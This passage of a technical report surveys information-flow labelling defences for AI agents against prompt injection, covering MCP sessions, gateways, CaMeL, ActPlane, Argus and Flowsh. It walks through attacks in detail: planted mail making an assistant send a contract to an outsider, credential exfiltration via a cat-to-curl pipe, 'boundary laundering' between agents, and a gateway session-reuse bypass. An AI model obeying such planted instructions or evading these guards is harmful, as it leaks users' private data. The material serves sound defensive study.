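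Alexander, who wrote the proposal to remove sessions, argues that they never had a settled meaning. ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, and Claude.ai did the same until recently. Most desktop programs opened one at launch and kept it until they closed, while web clients typically opened one per page load. Almost no client resumed a session after disconnecting. Server developers therefore couldn't predict whether a session would cover one call, one conversation or a day's work.

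Sessions were also inflexible. The shopping agents need to share a basket but keep separate browsers, and with sessions they must share both or neither. Handles let the main agent decide separately whether to share each one. Google's reasons were mainly about scale, since sessions tied each client to the copy of the server that held its state.

The change probably broke little ordinary software. Alexander reports an automated survey of 1,000 randomly chosen open-source MCP servers, in which 90% did not use the session ID in their own code. Only 2.5% stored application data under it, and 0.7% were proxies or gateways that used it for routing. But guards that track taint could depend far more on sessions than a typical server does.

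### What happens to a guard that files taint by session

Such a guard was already unreliable under the old protocol. Its record was empty at the start of every send if the client opened a new session for each call. If a desktop program kept one session all day, labels from the morning's work would restrict unrelated work in the afternoon. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts several open-source agent projects, describes a related hazard in which instructions from one conversation influence another because both share state through one copy of a server.

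After the revision, the header is missing, and the result depends on how the guard handles a missing key. If the guard creates a new record for each request, every send appears to come from an agent that has read nothing. If it files every request under the same blank key, all users' labels combine and the guard soon refuses almost everything. If it treats a missing key as an error, it refuses everything immediately. Users would quickly notice the second and third faults, but the first causes no visible error.

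Upgrading the server can be enough to lose the key, even if clients stay on the old version. Vaswani explains that the new software kit can serve old clients through a fallback that doesn't preserve their sessions. *The best open-source MCP gateways in 2026* (Agent Security Index, 2026) reports that Microsoft's gateway now accepts only clients that use the new version.

A guard that keeps one label per session, as SAMOS does, now has to define a session for itself. Alexander suggests using the authenticated user or a request-level correlation ID for logs and rate limits. Neither is ideal for tracking taint. Keeping one label per user is safe, but it combines everything Ana reads into a label that only gets stricter. A request-level ID puts the read and the send under separate labels. The guard needs an ID for the whole task, and the host is best placed to supply it because it tracks which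 calls belong to which conversation.

A handle is a poor replacement because it names a piece of stored data, and a task may use several handles or share one with another task. The model also chooses which handle to pass, so planted text could steer it to one that is not marked untrusted. Handles are still useful for looking up the label of the data they name. If an agent with an untrusted context writes to a basket, the basket's label should become untrusted for every agent that uses it.

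The revision changes very little for a host that keeps its own record. The host still receives every tool result and can store the labels under its own conversation ID, which never depended on the MCP session. If Ana's laptop both records the reads and checks the send, it blocks the theft under either version. A host still can't see data that one server passes directly to another, or changes that another agent makes to data behind a shared handle.

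### Security objections to handles

Pik (2026), in *New MCP Spec Opens Three New Attack Surfaces. Security, Get Ready*, warns of "handle hijacking". The model never had access to the old session ID, but a handle is part of the conversation and can end up in a support ticket or a shared transcript. Pik argues that anyone who has the handle can gain access. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, makes the same argument and calls for checks on every request.

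This is true only of servers that accept a handle without checking who sent it. Alexander recommends checking the handle together with the caller's identity on every call. Servers without a login should use at least 128 bits of secure randomness and give handles a limited lifetime. Old session IDs had the same weakness. Alexander notes that the official Python kit's session manager accepted a session ID without checking that the caller had created the session. Pik's article therefore overstates how secure old sessions were when it describes them as bound to the user.

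Zavodchik and colleagues, who work for the security company Akamai, credit the revision with ending protocol-level session hijacking. They worry most about information the client sends back. A server may give the client a state object to return later, and an attacker could alter it on the way. The specification tells developers to verify these objects but doesn't prescribe a method. Clients can also attach unsigned metadata to a request, such as a field claiming that the sender is an administrator. A guard that accepted labels in such a field could be given false ones in the same way.

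The identity check does not stop planted text from making Ana's own agent misuse Ana's own handle, a limit that matters more for data theft. The caller and the handle match, so the server allows the call. Kale's per-request checks would not catch this unless they included the history of what the agent had read. A guard with complete labels could still stop the agent from sending the data.

Explicit handles also create another store, which the inventory should include along with its expiry rule and the labels on the data it holds. In a design for running MCP servers on Amazon's Lambda service, the Agentic AI Foundation notes that such handles move continuity between calls into a "security-sensitive store".

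### One route's policy on another route's connection

Records can all be present and still produce the wrong decision if a component combines records that don't belong together. Guan (2026), in *Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway*, describes a fault of this kind in agentgateway, an open-source gateway. In Guan's test, a route called /sensitive led to one server under a policy that denied all traffic. A second route, /permissive, led to another server under a policy that allowed everything. The attack took four steps:

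1. The client started a session on /sensitive. The deny-all policy did not prevent this, and the gateway opened a connection to the sensitive server.
2. The gateway gave the client a session ID linked to that connection.
3. The client sent a tool call to /permissive, using the session ID from /sensitive.
4. The gateway took its policy from the current route and its connection from the session. It allowed the call and sent it to the sensitive server.

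The fault affected gateways that used MCP sessions and had several servers on different routes. The project published it as GHSA-mvgg-jvj2-4frq, with a severity score of 8.1 out of 10. Guan describes a reproduction, not a theft from a real company.

Version 1.4.0 fixed the fault by storing the identity of the chosen server group in each session record. The gateway now checks that the current request selects the same group before it resumes the session, and rejects the request if it doesn't. The developers also added a test that tries to reuse a session across servers. Guan separately found a fault in how the gateway inspected long requests.

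The new version of MCP has no protocol session to mix up in this way, but agentgateway still supports the old version and needs the check there. A label guard could make a similar mistake by combining one task's policy with another task's context label, much as GitHub's lockdown cache mixed up users. To guard against this, an operator can store in each record the user, task and destination it applies to, and compare them with the request before using the record.

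### How often large systems lose request metadata

The July revision also standardised the names of the fields that carry trace context, the identifiers engineers use to follow a request from service to service. A trace ID looks like a natural key for joining label records, so it matters how often such identifiers are lost in practice. Some of the best evidence on this comes from Meta and Alibaba, which both run very large numbers of small cooperating services.

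Huye, Shkuro and Sambasivan (2023), in *Lifting the veil on Meta's microservice architecture*, examined 6.5 million traces from one day at Meta. They compared three groups of requests and found that records of deep call paths were especially likely to end early. In the group for a service that ranks items such as posts, 80% of the paths that reached a depth of three stopped at a service with no trace record of its own. Most traces in that group were too shallow to have this problem, with an average depth of 2.3.

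Meta deliberately limits how much tracing data it collects, so the 80% isn't a rate of accidental loss. The missing records also include dropped messages and services that don't support tracing. Two of the system's other limits resemble break points in Ana's map. Work that continues after a service has replied may go into a separate trace, much as a background task can lose its label. A long enough pause splits one trace into pieces, and the later analysis may process only the first piece.

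Alibaba's data is better evidence of identifiers going wrong in transit. *Systemizing and Mitigating Topological Inconsistencies in Alibaba's Microservice Call-graph Datasets* (Huye, Liu and Sambasivan, 2024) analysed about 20 million traces from 2021 and a 12-hour sample from 2022. Each call should have had its own ID, but some services gave the same ID to several calls. This error produced extra records in 30.16% of the 2021 traces and 6.86% of the 2022 traces. Data loss also removed every record of at least one call in 35.23% of the 2021 traces and 11.42% of the 2022 traces. Software that followed Alibaba's specification would have ignored these faults without reporting them and drawn the wrong path.

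These percentages don't translate directly into a loss rate for agent labels. A tracing system can lose its log of a call that carried the right identifier, which wouldn't affect a guard that reads the identifier from the call itself. The Alibaba figures also count traces with at least one fault, and a trace may contain many calls. But the method would miss some serious losses. For example, if a service replaced the ID of the whole trace, the result could look like two complete traces.

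The studies are still good evidence that metadata often goes missing or becomes ambiguous when many teams must pass it along correctly. Even if each crossing independently lost only 1% of labels, a task with five crossings would lose its label about 5% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵). An attacker who discovers which crossing loses labels can exploit it every time, so the average rate would understate the risk.

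## Choosing which component keeps the labels

Operators can repair each break on a map like Ana's, or they can keep the labels in a component that handles more of the data. The main candidates are the agent program, a gateway between the agent and its tools, and the operating system the agent runs on. These components receive different information about the same theft. When Ana's assistant emails the contract to the outsider, the agent program has the text, the recipient's address and the conversation so far. A gateway has only the tool calls routed through it. The operating system has a record of an opened file and a network connection, but usually not of the recipient.

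### Inside the agent program

The best-known design that keeps labels inside the agent is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind and others published in 2025. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal for an agent with two language models (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*). In that proposal, a planning model takes the user's request and can call tools, while a reading model that can't call tools processes untrusted text. The planning model never receives that text and refers to the reading model's output only by a name such as "$email-summary-1", so instructions in an email can't change the plan.

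An attacker can still change the data the plan uses. In an example from the CaMeL paper, a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in meeting notes and send him a document. A line planted in the notes could make the reading model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The agent would then carry out the steps the user wanted but send the document to the attacker.

CaMeL addresses this by labelling every value separately:

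1. The planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. A custom interpreter runs the program. When a step has to extract something from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to the reading model, which must answer in a fixed format, such as an email address.
3. The interpreter attaches a label to each value, which CaMeL calls a capability. The label records where the value came from and who may read it. Any value computed from others inherits their labels.
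4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments' labels against that tool's policy. It then makes the call, refuses it or asks the user.

For Ana's request to deal with the morning's mail, the planning model has to write the program before any model has read the mail. It might guess that some senders want documents:

```
for message in get_new_mail():
    title = ask_reader("Which document does this request?", message)
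    document = find_file(title)
    send_email(to=message.sender, attachment=document)
```

The outsider's message sets `title` to the name of the contract, so `document` carries the readers {Ana, Ben}. The outsider isn't in that set, so the interpreter blocks the email. If Cho then asks for the public price list, the program sends it, because nothing in it came from the contract. A single label for the whole context would have blocked the reply to Cho, since the agent had already opened the contract.

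This design makes the agent less flexible. Untrusted data can decide which branch of the program runs but can't add a step that the planning model didn't include, so the agent can't adapt to an unexpected request in a message. The planning model must also be given the format of every tool's output in advance, because it writes the code that handles the output without access to any of it.

Reported task completion rates for CaMeL vary widely. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives a rate of 67% on the AgentDojo benchmark, while *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) gives 77%. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted CaMeL's released code and found that none of 629 attacks succeeded, but that the agent completed only 29 of 97 tasks when there was no attack.

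The tool policies probably explain part of this gap. In tests reported in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL blocked every attack with the policies on but completed far fewer tasks. With the policies off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one of the models. In another test without policies, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a loop that carried out whatever instructions the file contained, which gave the file's author control of the tools. Separating the two models is therefore not enough, and checking the labels reduces the number of tasks completed. When label checks were turned on in *SPA*, which also fixes the plan in advance, its completion rate on AgentDojo fell from 53.0% to 29.0%.

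CaMeL lowers task completion less with better models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL without policies on a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. Completion fell by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest.

The planner split is also optional. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes TACIT, which tracks labels in an ordinary agent loop and completes about as many AgentDojo tasks as CaMeL. The benchmark counted one attack against TACIT as successful, but the agent had booked the right hotel and only quoted reviews that mentioned the attacker's hotel.

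In-agent tracking relies on the interpreter, the policies and the user's request being sound. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, point out that someone can trick a user into pasting a malicious request. They also warn that policies can multiply in a firm with hundreds of tools, and that the second model adds delay. At one to two seconds per call, reading ten emails can add more than ten seconds. Labels on values also miss some implicit flows, such as when a program reveals a secret number by how many times it contacts a website.

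### Where the agent's own record ends

Kim and colleagues found that a shell command can move data without the agent program recording it. If a planted instruction has altered Ana's weekly report script so that it opens the contract and uploads it, the agent program still records only one call, "run report.sh".

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness by running Fides, the tool-level tracker by Costa and colleagues, on 190 recorded coding sessions. In 114 of them, the agent broke a rule taken from a real software project, either directly through a tool call or inside a script or a harmless-looking file. Fides handled only 41 of the 114 violations correctly, and almost none of those hidden in harmless-looking files. Many of the rules were about matters such as running tests before saving changes, so the result doesn't measure data theft, but a script that steals data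 would escape the tracker in the same way.

Calls to other agents create a different gap. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with its own copy of CaMeL. The user asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. One record in the applicant database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinating agent kept this text from their planning models. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the notification agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user. The notification agent emailed the applicants' data to the attacker.

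Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that in any system with at least two agents and one tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data control an agent's plan if the agents can pass tool results to one another. On their benchmark of multi-agent tasks, giving each agent its own CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. Every remaining success used boundary laundering, so an attacker who targeted that boundary could probably do much better. A version that sends instructions and data separately, and rejects instructions that depend on tool output, cut the rate to zero.

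### At a gateway

A gateway can track labels without any change to the agent's code. With SAMOS, a gateway developed by researchers at Brown University and IBM, the user replaces the list of MCP servers in the agent's settings with the gateway's address. The gateway then gives the agent access to those servers' tools. This suits a firm that buys its agents and can't rewrite them.

SAMOS labels tools instead of individual pieces of data. The developer or administrator gives each tool a read level and a write level, each either high or low. A tool that reads private repositories has a high read level, and a tool that writes to public ones has a low write level. Each session starts at low unless the user sets it to high, and the gateway updates the session's level after each call. Ntousakis doesn't specify how a low read affects a high session. The update needs to be a join, which keeps the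 higher of the two levels, because otherwise reading a public page after a private file would reset the session to low.

In the GitHub theft, reading the public issues marks the session as low, so SAMOS blocks the private read requested in the planted issue. This is stricter than Denning's rule, which would allow the private read, raise the context's label and block the later public write. SAMOS stops the attack one step earlier, but it also prevents a maintainer who has read a public bug report from reading a private file needed to fix the bug. Ntousakis suggests using a separate session and agent when a task needs both kinds of data.

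GitHub's file-reading tool serves both public and private repositories, so Ntousakis proposes either changing it to return the repository's level with each result or replacing it with two tools, one for public files and one for private. With two tools, the model chooses which to call, so private files are safe only if the public tool itself blocks access to them.

Ana's mail tool doesn't fit a single level either. Suppose her assistant reads mail, opens the contract and sends mail, all through SAMOS. If the sending tool has a low write level because it can reach outsiders, the gateway blocks both the theft and an email to Ben. If the tool has a high write level, the gateway allows both. Two levels per tool can't express the reader set {Ana, Ben}. A gateway could read the recipient's address from the call and keep full sets of readers, but someone would still have to supply the contract's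 label.

SAMOS assumes that tools behave as their labels describe, which is a large assumption given how easily Li and colleagues inserted malicious tools into agents' work. As a partial remedy, administrators can also list the network addresses, files and programs each tool needs, and run the tool in a container that blocks everything else. People have to write all these annotations by hand. The GitHub case is a worked example with no measurements of speed, completed tasks or false refusals, so it shows that the method can work but not how well in daily use.

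The gateway also misses shell commands and cached documents. Administrators have to block other routes to the tools, because otherwise one extra server in the agent's settings will bypass the gateway.

### In the operating system

The operating system handles every file a program opens and every connection it makes, including those made by scripts. In the 2000s, three research systems used this control to enforce labels. Asbestos and HiStar were new operating systems, and Flume added labels to Linux. In these systems, each process carries a label, which the system checks when the process communicates with another process, a file or the network. A virus scanner can then read every file on a disk but can't send any of them out, even if its author is malicious. Only a process with a specific privilege can remove a label.

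Two systems published in 2026 apply similar tracking to agents. Both use eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel. They work with existing agents and need no new operating system.

ActPlane stores a set of labels for each process, file and network address as a 64-bit number, with one bit per label. If the contract sets the first bit and the customer list sets the second, a process that reads both has both bits set (01 OR 10 = 11). Labels spread through child processes, files and network connections. A rule might forbid any process with the contract's bit from connecting outside the firm.

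ActPlane handled 75.8% of the 190 coding sessions correctly, compared with 48.9% for Fides. It missed 28 of the 114 violations and wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 sessions that obeyed the rules, while Fides wrongly interfered with 24. Zheng and colleagues built the benchmark to include actions that tool-level guards miss, so the gap between the two systems would be smaller for an agent that never runs scripts.

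Explaining each refusal made the agent much more likely to comply. A version of ActPlane that returned only a generic denial detected almost as many violations as the full version (75.4% against 77.2%). But the agent went on to comply in only 31.4% of those cases, compared with 97.7% when the denial identified the broken rule and explained how to fix the problem. This is good evidence for reporting failures clearly, at least when the agent is cooperative and has made a mistake.

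ActPlane added little overhead. With 32 rules, a recorded agent workload took 1.9% longer, and a build of the Linux kernel, which opens files constantly, took 6.5% longer. With 100 rules, the overhead stayed below 8.4%.

Argus, described by Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection*, tracks data from a list of sensitive files, such as stored passwords and keys. In one example, a user asks an agent to fix a failing test, and a file in the project tells the agent to upload the user's cloud credentials:

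1. The agent runs a command in which one program, `cat`, reads the credentials and passes them through a pipe to another, `curl`, which sends data to websites.
2. When `cat` opens the credentials file, the kernel marks the process as tainted.
3. When `cat` writes to the pipe, the pipe becomes tainted, and `curl` becomes tainted when it reads from the pipe.
4. When `curl` tries to connect to the attacker's site, Argus pauses it. The user's request didn't mention the site, so Argus ends `curl` and leaves the agent running to finish the task.

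Child processes inherit their parent's taint, and a tainted process that opens a file for writing taints the file. Saving the credentials to an archive and uploading it later doesn't remove the taint.

Kashyap and colleagues tested Argus on 126 attacks and 43 harmless tasks in which agents ran real shell commands. They ran each scenario five times and counted an attack as successful if it worked even once.

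| Model | Attacks succeeding without Argus | Attacks succeeding with Argus | Harmless runs with a false alarm | Tasks completed without and with Argus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0.0% | 98.4%, 98.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% | 100.0%, 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 96.8%, 96.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% | 98.4%, 97.6% |

Argus helped every model, but many attacks still succeeded. It was least effective against instructions hidden in files, web pages and search results. For every model except Opus, between 53% and 80% of these attacks still succeeded, because they used the same file reads and web requests as normal work. The results also reflect more than taint tracking, because Argus uses one language model to help work out what the user has authorised and a second to judge cases that fixed rules can't settle.

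On the same attacks with GPT-5.1, Argus stopped 61.1% and CaMeL stopped 54.8%. Argus also completed 98.2% of tasks, compared with 77.0% for CaMeL. These results don't establish which is safer, because Argus's developers designed the test around shell commands, where a kernel defence has an advantage, and CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks in SecureClaw's AgentDojo run. Argus took about 21 milliseconds to attach to an agent, but Kashyap and colleagues didn't measure how much it slows the agent afterwards.

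Both systems rely on the kernel and on whoever loads the rules. ActPlane also lets the agent add rules for itself, and injected text could influence those rules. The agent can't weaken rules loaded before it started, so those are the ones to rely on against an attacker.

### What the kernel can't distinguish

The kernel tracks whole processes and files. When the assistant reads the contract and the outsider's email, both texts enter one process, which sends them to a language model and receives an answer. The kernel has no record of which sentence led to which part of the answer. In Argus, for example, a command's output returns to the agent through a pipe, so once the agent has displayed a secret file, the agent and all its later commands stay tainted for the rest of the session. This is effectively a context label for the whole process, and it causes the same over-tainting.

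Labels for incoming data are coarse too. All of Ana's mail arrives over a connection to the firm's mail server, so a kernel monitor can't directly distinguish Ben's messages from the outsider's. Kim and colleagues accept a similar limit in Flowsh, their shell for agents. It gives all data from one website the same label, so everything from GitHub is equally trusted, whoever wrote it.

Outgoing mail is an even bigger problem for Ana. A kernel guard can't distinguish the theft from a legitimate email to Ben, because both appear as a connection to the firm's mail server and the recipient's name is encrypted. It must either allow both or refuse all mail after the assistant opens the contract. The guard would do much better against an attacker who told the assistant to upload the contract directly to an unfamiliar site.

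The kernel's record also covers only one machine. Zheng and colleagues ran ActPlane on 361 tasks that asked an agent to do something unsafe. It prevented 78 of the 106 unsafe outcomes that occurred without it. Some of the 28 it missed were file uploads or database changes inside a separate service, where ActPlane had no hooks. Argus relies on all the work for a task descending from one process, so it can't connect the actions of agents that run separately. DStar, a research system, extended operating-system labels to several machines by sending them with messages, but neither ActPlane nor Argus does this.

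### Combining two records

Combining the agent's record with the operating system's makes most sense when an agent can run shell commands. The agent program knows who wrote an email, and the operating system knows which files a script opened. Flowsh joins the two kinds of information. For each command, it computes

shell label = context label ⊔ argument labels ⊔ labels of files opened ⊔ labels of sites contacted

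and attaches the result to the command's output and to any files it changes. The agent adds the output's label to its own context. In Ana's altered report script, Flowsh would add the contract's label when the script opened the file, and check the upload against the combined label before sending anything.

If Flowsh's monitor fails to record a file access, Flowsh gives the command the most restrictive label available, because the command might have read anything. To make missed records rare, Flowsh pauses the command when its queue of records is three-quarters full.

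Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox that asks for approval whenever it can't guarantee safety. Flowsh cut approvals per completed task by a factor of 5.8 on 17 office-style tasks and by a factor of 22.5 on a benchmark of command-line work. However, it completed 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points fewer tasks, respectively. When Flowsh ran without approvals, none of the prompt-injection attacks succeeded. These are the strongest results for any placement here, though the designers tested their own prototype.

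Two records can also disagree. In the CaMeL example, the agent program labels Cho's price list public, but the kernel has only one label for the process that holds both the list and the contract. The kernel would therefore block an email that the agent program allows. The reverse happens when the agent program has marked an outsider's email as untrusted but the kernel treats everything from the firm's mail server as trusted.

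The safe rule is to join the two labels so that the stricter one applies. Applying this rule everywhere would lose the precision that makes CaMeL useful. A designer can keep more of that precision by using separate processes for steps that handle different data, so that the kernel's labels follow the same divisions as the agent's.

The two records may also use different kinds of labels. If a gateway stores only "high", an agent program can't determine from that label that Ben may read the contract. The program would have to treat the contract as readable only by Ana, or look up the original label.

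If Ana approves an unusual email in the agent program but her approval doesn't reach the kernel guard, the guard will still block the email. But if the guard accepts any approval message from the agent, an injected instruction could forge one. Flowsh avoids both problems for network requests. It gives each blocked request an identifier tied to one label and one destination, prompts the user directly, and lifts the block for a single command.

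### Matching the placement to the deployment

The best place to keep the labels depends on the agent. If an operator controls the agent's code and the agent has no shell, labels inside the program give the most precise decisions, and a kernel monitor adds little. If the agent can run arbitrary commands, labels inside the program are not enough. A gateway is most useful when the agent's code is closed and its tools are all remote.

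| Deployment | Where to keep labels | What else it needs | Main remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own agent, no shell, tools are functions in the same program | Agent program | A policy for each tool | What outside services do with the data |
| Closed agent that uses only remote tools | Gateway | A block on direct connections to tools | Reads from caches, and data shown in answers |
| Own coding agent with a shell, on Linux | Agent program and operating system | Labels passed into each command and back with its output | Different authors on one website |
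| Closed coding agent with a shell, on Linux | Operating system | A list of sensitive files and approved destinations | Recipients hidden inside mail or chat services |
| Own coding agent on Windows or macOS | Agent program, plus the kernel of a Linux virtual machine that runs all commands | Labels on folders shared with the virtual machine | Programs that run outside the virtual machine |
| Several agents on different machines | Each agent program | Labels sent with every message, and refusal of unlabelled messages | Any service that drops the labels |

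## Carrying labels across services and into stored data

When no single component handles both the reads and the send, the label has to travel with the data. Researchers worked out how to do this for ordinary programs long before AI agents existed. Their main lesson, that a label protects data only if the receiving machine will enforce it, still applies.

### Sending labels between machines

Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and Mazières built DStar to extend operating-system labels across a network, and presented it in *Securing Distributed Systems with Information Flow Control* (2008). Each machine runs a trusted program called an exporter, and processes holding labelled data can reach the network only through it. Sending a message takes four steps:

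1. The exporter translates the process's label from the local system's format into one that all the machines share.
2. It checks that the owner of every secret in the label trusts the receiving machine with that secret.
3. If so, it sends the message with the label attached. If not, it sends nothing.
4. The receiving exporter translates the label into its own system's format and applies it to the process that gets the message.

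Owners sign certificates for the machines they trust. A secret's shared name includes the public key of the exporter that created it, so any machine can verify a certificate without a central authority. In Ana's firm, the file server could create a name for the contract's secrecy and sign certificates for her laptop and the gateway. The laptop could then pass the contract to the gateway, but not to a machine without a certificate.

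*Fabric*, by Liu, George and colleagues (2009), deals with machines whose owners don't trust one another. A compromised machine should be able to harm only the people who chose to trust it, so Fabric lets a machine store or copy an object only if the object's label allows that machine to hold it. Most outside tool servers also belong to owners who lack this mutual trust. If Ana's assistant sends the contract to another company's translation service, an attached label can't make the service keep the text secret, so the guard has to decide whether to allow the transfer before the assistant sends anything.

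DStar and Fabric both need software built for labels. Zavou, Portokalidis and Keromytis tried to avoid this requirement with *Taint-Exchange* (2011), which intercepts the system calls that programs use for network connections and pipes. It mixes taint tags into the outgoing data and separates them at the other end. They reported moderate overhead on lmbench, a set of small operating-system speed tests. However, both machines must run the tracker. The fine-grained tags also lose most of their value once the data enters a language model.

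Meta runs a system of this general type, called Policy Zones, in production. The system, which Meta described in 2024, limits the purposes for which Meta's services may use people's data. Engineers annotate data such as database tables and request parameters. When code reads annotated data, Policy Zones applies the restriction to the rest of that request or batch job and checks where the data goes next. Engineers start in a mode that only logs violations, deal with the flows it reports, and then turn on blocking. Policy Zones is good evidence that labels can cross many services inside one very large company. But Meta controls the code on both sides of each crossing, and the system is mainly meant to catch engineers' mistakes, not attackers' text in a model's context.

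### Labels inside MCP messages

An agent's tools often come from several companies, so their labels need a common format. Microsoft and GitHub built one in 2026 using `_meta`, a field in which MCP clients and servers can attach extra information to a message. Microsoft explains that clients that don't use the labels can still work with servers that send them. Because each request carries its own labels, the format also suits the version of MCP without sessions, which GitHub (2026) adopted for its server before the official release.

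Suppose Ana asks her assistant to email Ben a summary of the contract, and the assistant has also read the outsider's message. The request could carry these labels:

```
"_meta": {
  "com.github.ifc/labels": {
    "$": {
      "confidentiality": ["ana", "ben"],
      "integrity": "untrusted"
    },
    "$.arguments.to": {
      "confidentiality": "public",
      "integrity": "trusted"
    }
  }
}
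```

The keys are in JSONPath, a standard notation for pointing to part of a JSON document. Here `$` means the whole request and `$.arguments.to` means the recipient's address, which came from Ana herself. Any part without its own label takes the label of whatever contains it. A client that keeps only one context label, such as GitHub's command-line coding agent, Copilot CLI, sends just the `$` entry.

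A server can also advertise a policy for each tool when a client requests its tool list. In the prototype, these policies are written in Rego, a language for access rules. Microsoft's sample policy for posting to a Teams channel applies Kolluri and colleagues' two rules. To check "permitted flow", the policy engine gets the channel's current members from the server. If some of them aren't allowed to read the text, the engine asks the user and lists the people who would gain access.

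One weakness of the sample is that the policy would allow the message if the server's reply contained no member list. In Rego, a set built from a missing list is empty, so the set of unauthorised members would be empty.

Microsoft released an open-source gateway that labels results from servers that don't produce labels themselves. For each tool, an administrator must give it a description of the output's structure, a Python function that computes the result's labels from the arguments' labels, and a policy. That is a lot of work for a firm with hundreds of tools. Microsoft suggests an easier fallback that assumes every argument may reappear in the result, and marks results from outside sources as untrusted and results from tools that need a login as private.

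The design is still experimental. Copilot CLI enforces policies only for selected GitHub tools and doesn't yet support other MCP servers. GitHub's server labels each result as a whole, so the hits in a list of search results can't have separate labels. The gateway covers selected tools from Microsoft's own office servers. Users have to switch these features on. Microsoft plans to work with the MCP community on a proposal to make labels part of the protocol.

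### The competing proposal and servers that lie

MCP already has a simpler way to describe risk, but it covers only tools and not the data they return. A server can annotate a tool with hints about whether it only reads, whether it can destroy data, whether repeating a call is safe and whether it reaches outside systems. If a hint is missing, clients should assume the riskier value.

The proposal SEP-1913, by Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, would add annotations to the data itself. Morrow's November 2025 summary in Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862* lists fields for sensitivity, privacy, outside origin, suspected malicious activity and attribution. Both requests and results would carry the annotations, and mixed results could have a separate annotation for each item. Sensitivity could rise during a session but never fall, so sensitivity labels would combine as a join.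 Unlike Microsoft's format, the proposal marks data as private with a simple flag, which can't express that Ben may read the contract and Cho may not.

SEP-1913 was still a draft on 20 April 2026, according to Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*. The charter sets up a group that can recommend changes but not adopt them, and one of its open questions is whether tool responses should carry annotations at all. An operator who needs labels now would have to use `_meta`, the field Model Context Protocol recommends for trying out new annotations. Model Context Protocol warns, however, that off-the-shelf clients won't read a key they don't recognise.

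Both designs rely on servers to label their own data, and a malicious server can label it falsely. When the first hints were under discussion, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers entirely. As a compromise, the specification defines every annotation as a hint that clients should distrust if it comes from an untrusted server. A server-supplied policy deserves at least as much suspicion, because a malicious server could advertise one that allows everything.

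A host can limit the damage without ignoring the labels. It can set a minimum label for each server and join it with whatever the server declares:

effective label = declared label ⊔ minimum label for that server

Suppose an unfamiliar notes server, which Ana logs in to, declares its results (trusted, public). If the host's minimum for that server is (untrusted, {Ana}), joining the two labels gives (untrusted, {Ana}), so the false label has no effect. The server could still declare a label that is too strict, but that would only block legitimate work. For the firm's own file server, the minimum could be (trusted, public), so that the host uses the declared label unchanged. DStar is similar in that a machine's authority over a secret depends on what the secret's owner has signed.

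The host or a gateway should combine the labels because, as Krakauer and Schaad point out in *Where Does MCP Security End?* (2026), no server can observe the other servers sharing its context.

### Honest mistakes in GitHub's labels

Servers can also mislabel data by mistake. In May 2026, a GitHub developer proposed code to label the results of searches that cover several repositories (gokhanarkan, 2026, *Add ifc label for search_issues tool*). In the first version, one match from a public repository made the whole result public, so a search that returned one public issue and one private issue would have labelled the private text as readable by anyone. A reviewer noticed, and the final version marks the result private if any match is private. The original code had automated tests, but they checked for the wrong answer because the developer had reversed the rule for combining labels.

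Another fault was that when GitHub's server couldn't determine whether a repository was private, an early version of the file-reading code labelled the file public. After review, gokhanarkan (2026) changed the code in *Add ifc label for get_file_contents tool* to return the file with no label, explaining that the label was "best-effort metadata, not security gating yet". Omitting the label is safer than applying a false one only if the guard doesn't treat unlabelled files as public.

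Later that month, pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), the published documentation for GitHub's labels, replaced lists of readers with the single word "private". The client looks up the readers only when data is about to leave, which saves many requests and uses the current list of collaborators. But the word doesn't identify the repository, so if a search matches two private repositories, the client has to work out which ones from the result, look up both lists and take the people on both.

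The documentation and Microsoft's account also differ on integrity. Microsoft describes issues from private repositories as trusted, while GitHub's code marks all issues as untrusted because attackers may control their text. GitHub's stricter labeling is better for a firm that automatically copies customers' complaints into a private issue tracker.

### Signatures and a ledger

When labels pass through other agents, an agent that has followed planted instructions may change them. *Agentic AI Defense* tests a defence that combines signed labels with a ledger, which records where each result came from and can't be edited by the agents.

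A trusted layer between the agents and their tools keeps both. When a tool returns a result, the layer creates a record with the result's text, the tool's name, a trust label, a description of the origin and the identifiers of the inputs. It signs the record with an HMAC, a checksum that only someone with a secret key can compute. The agent gets the result and an identifier for the record, but never the key. For each agent, the layer also lists the untrusted results that have entered its context.

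Before a critical call, such as sending an email, the layer makes these checks:

1. It looks up the records for the call's arguments and for everything those arguments depend on.
2. It recomputes each signature and blocks the call if one doesn't match.
3. It blocks the call if a record is missing or any record is untrusted.
4. It blocks the call if an untrusted result has entered the agent's context, even if no argument refers to it, unless someone with authority has cleared that result.

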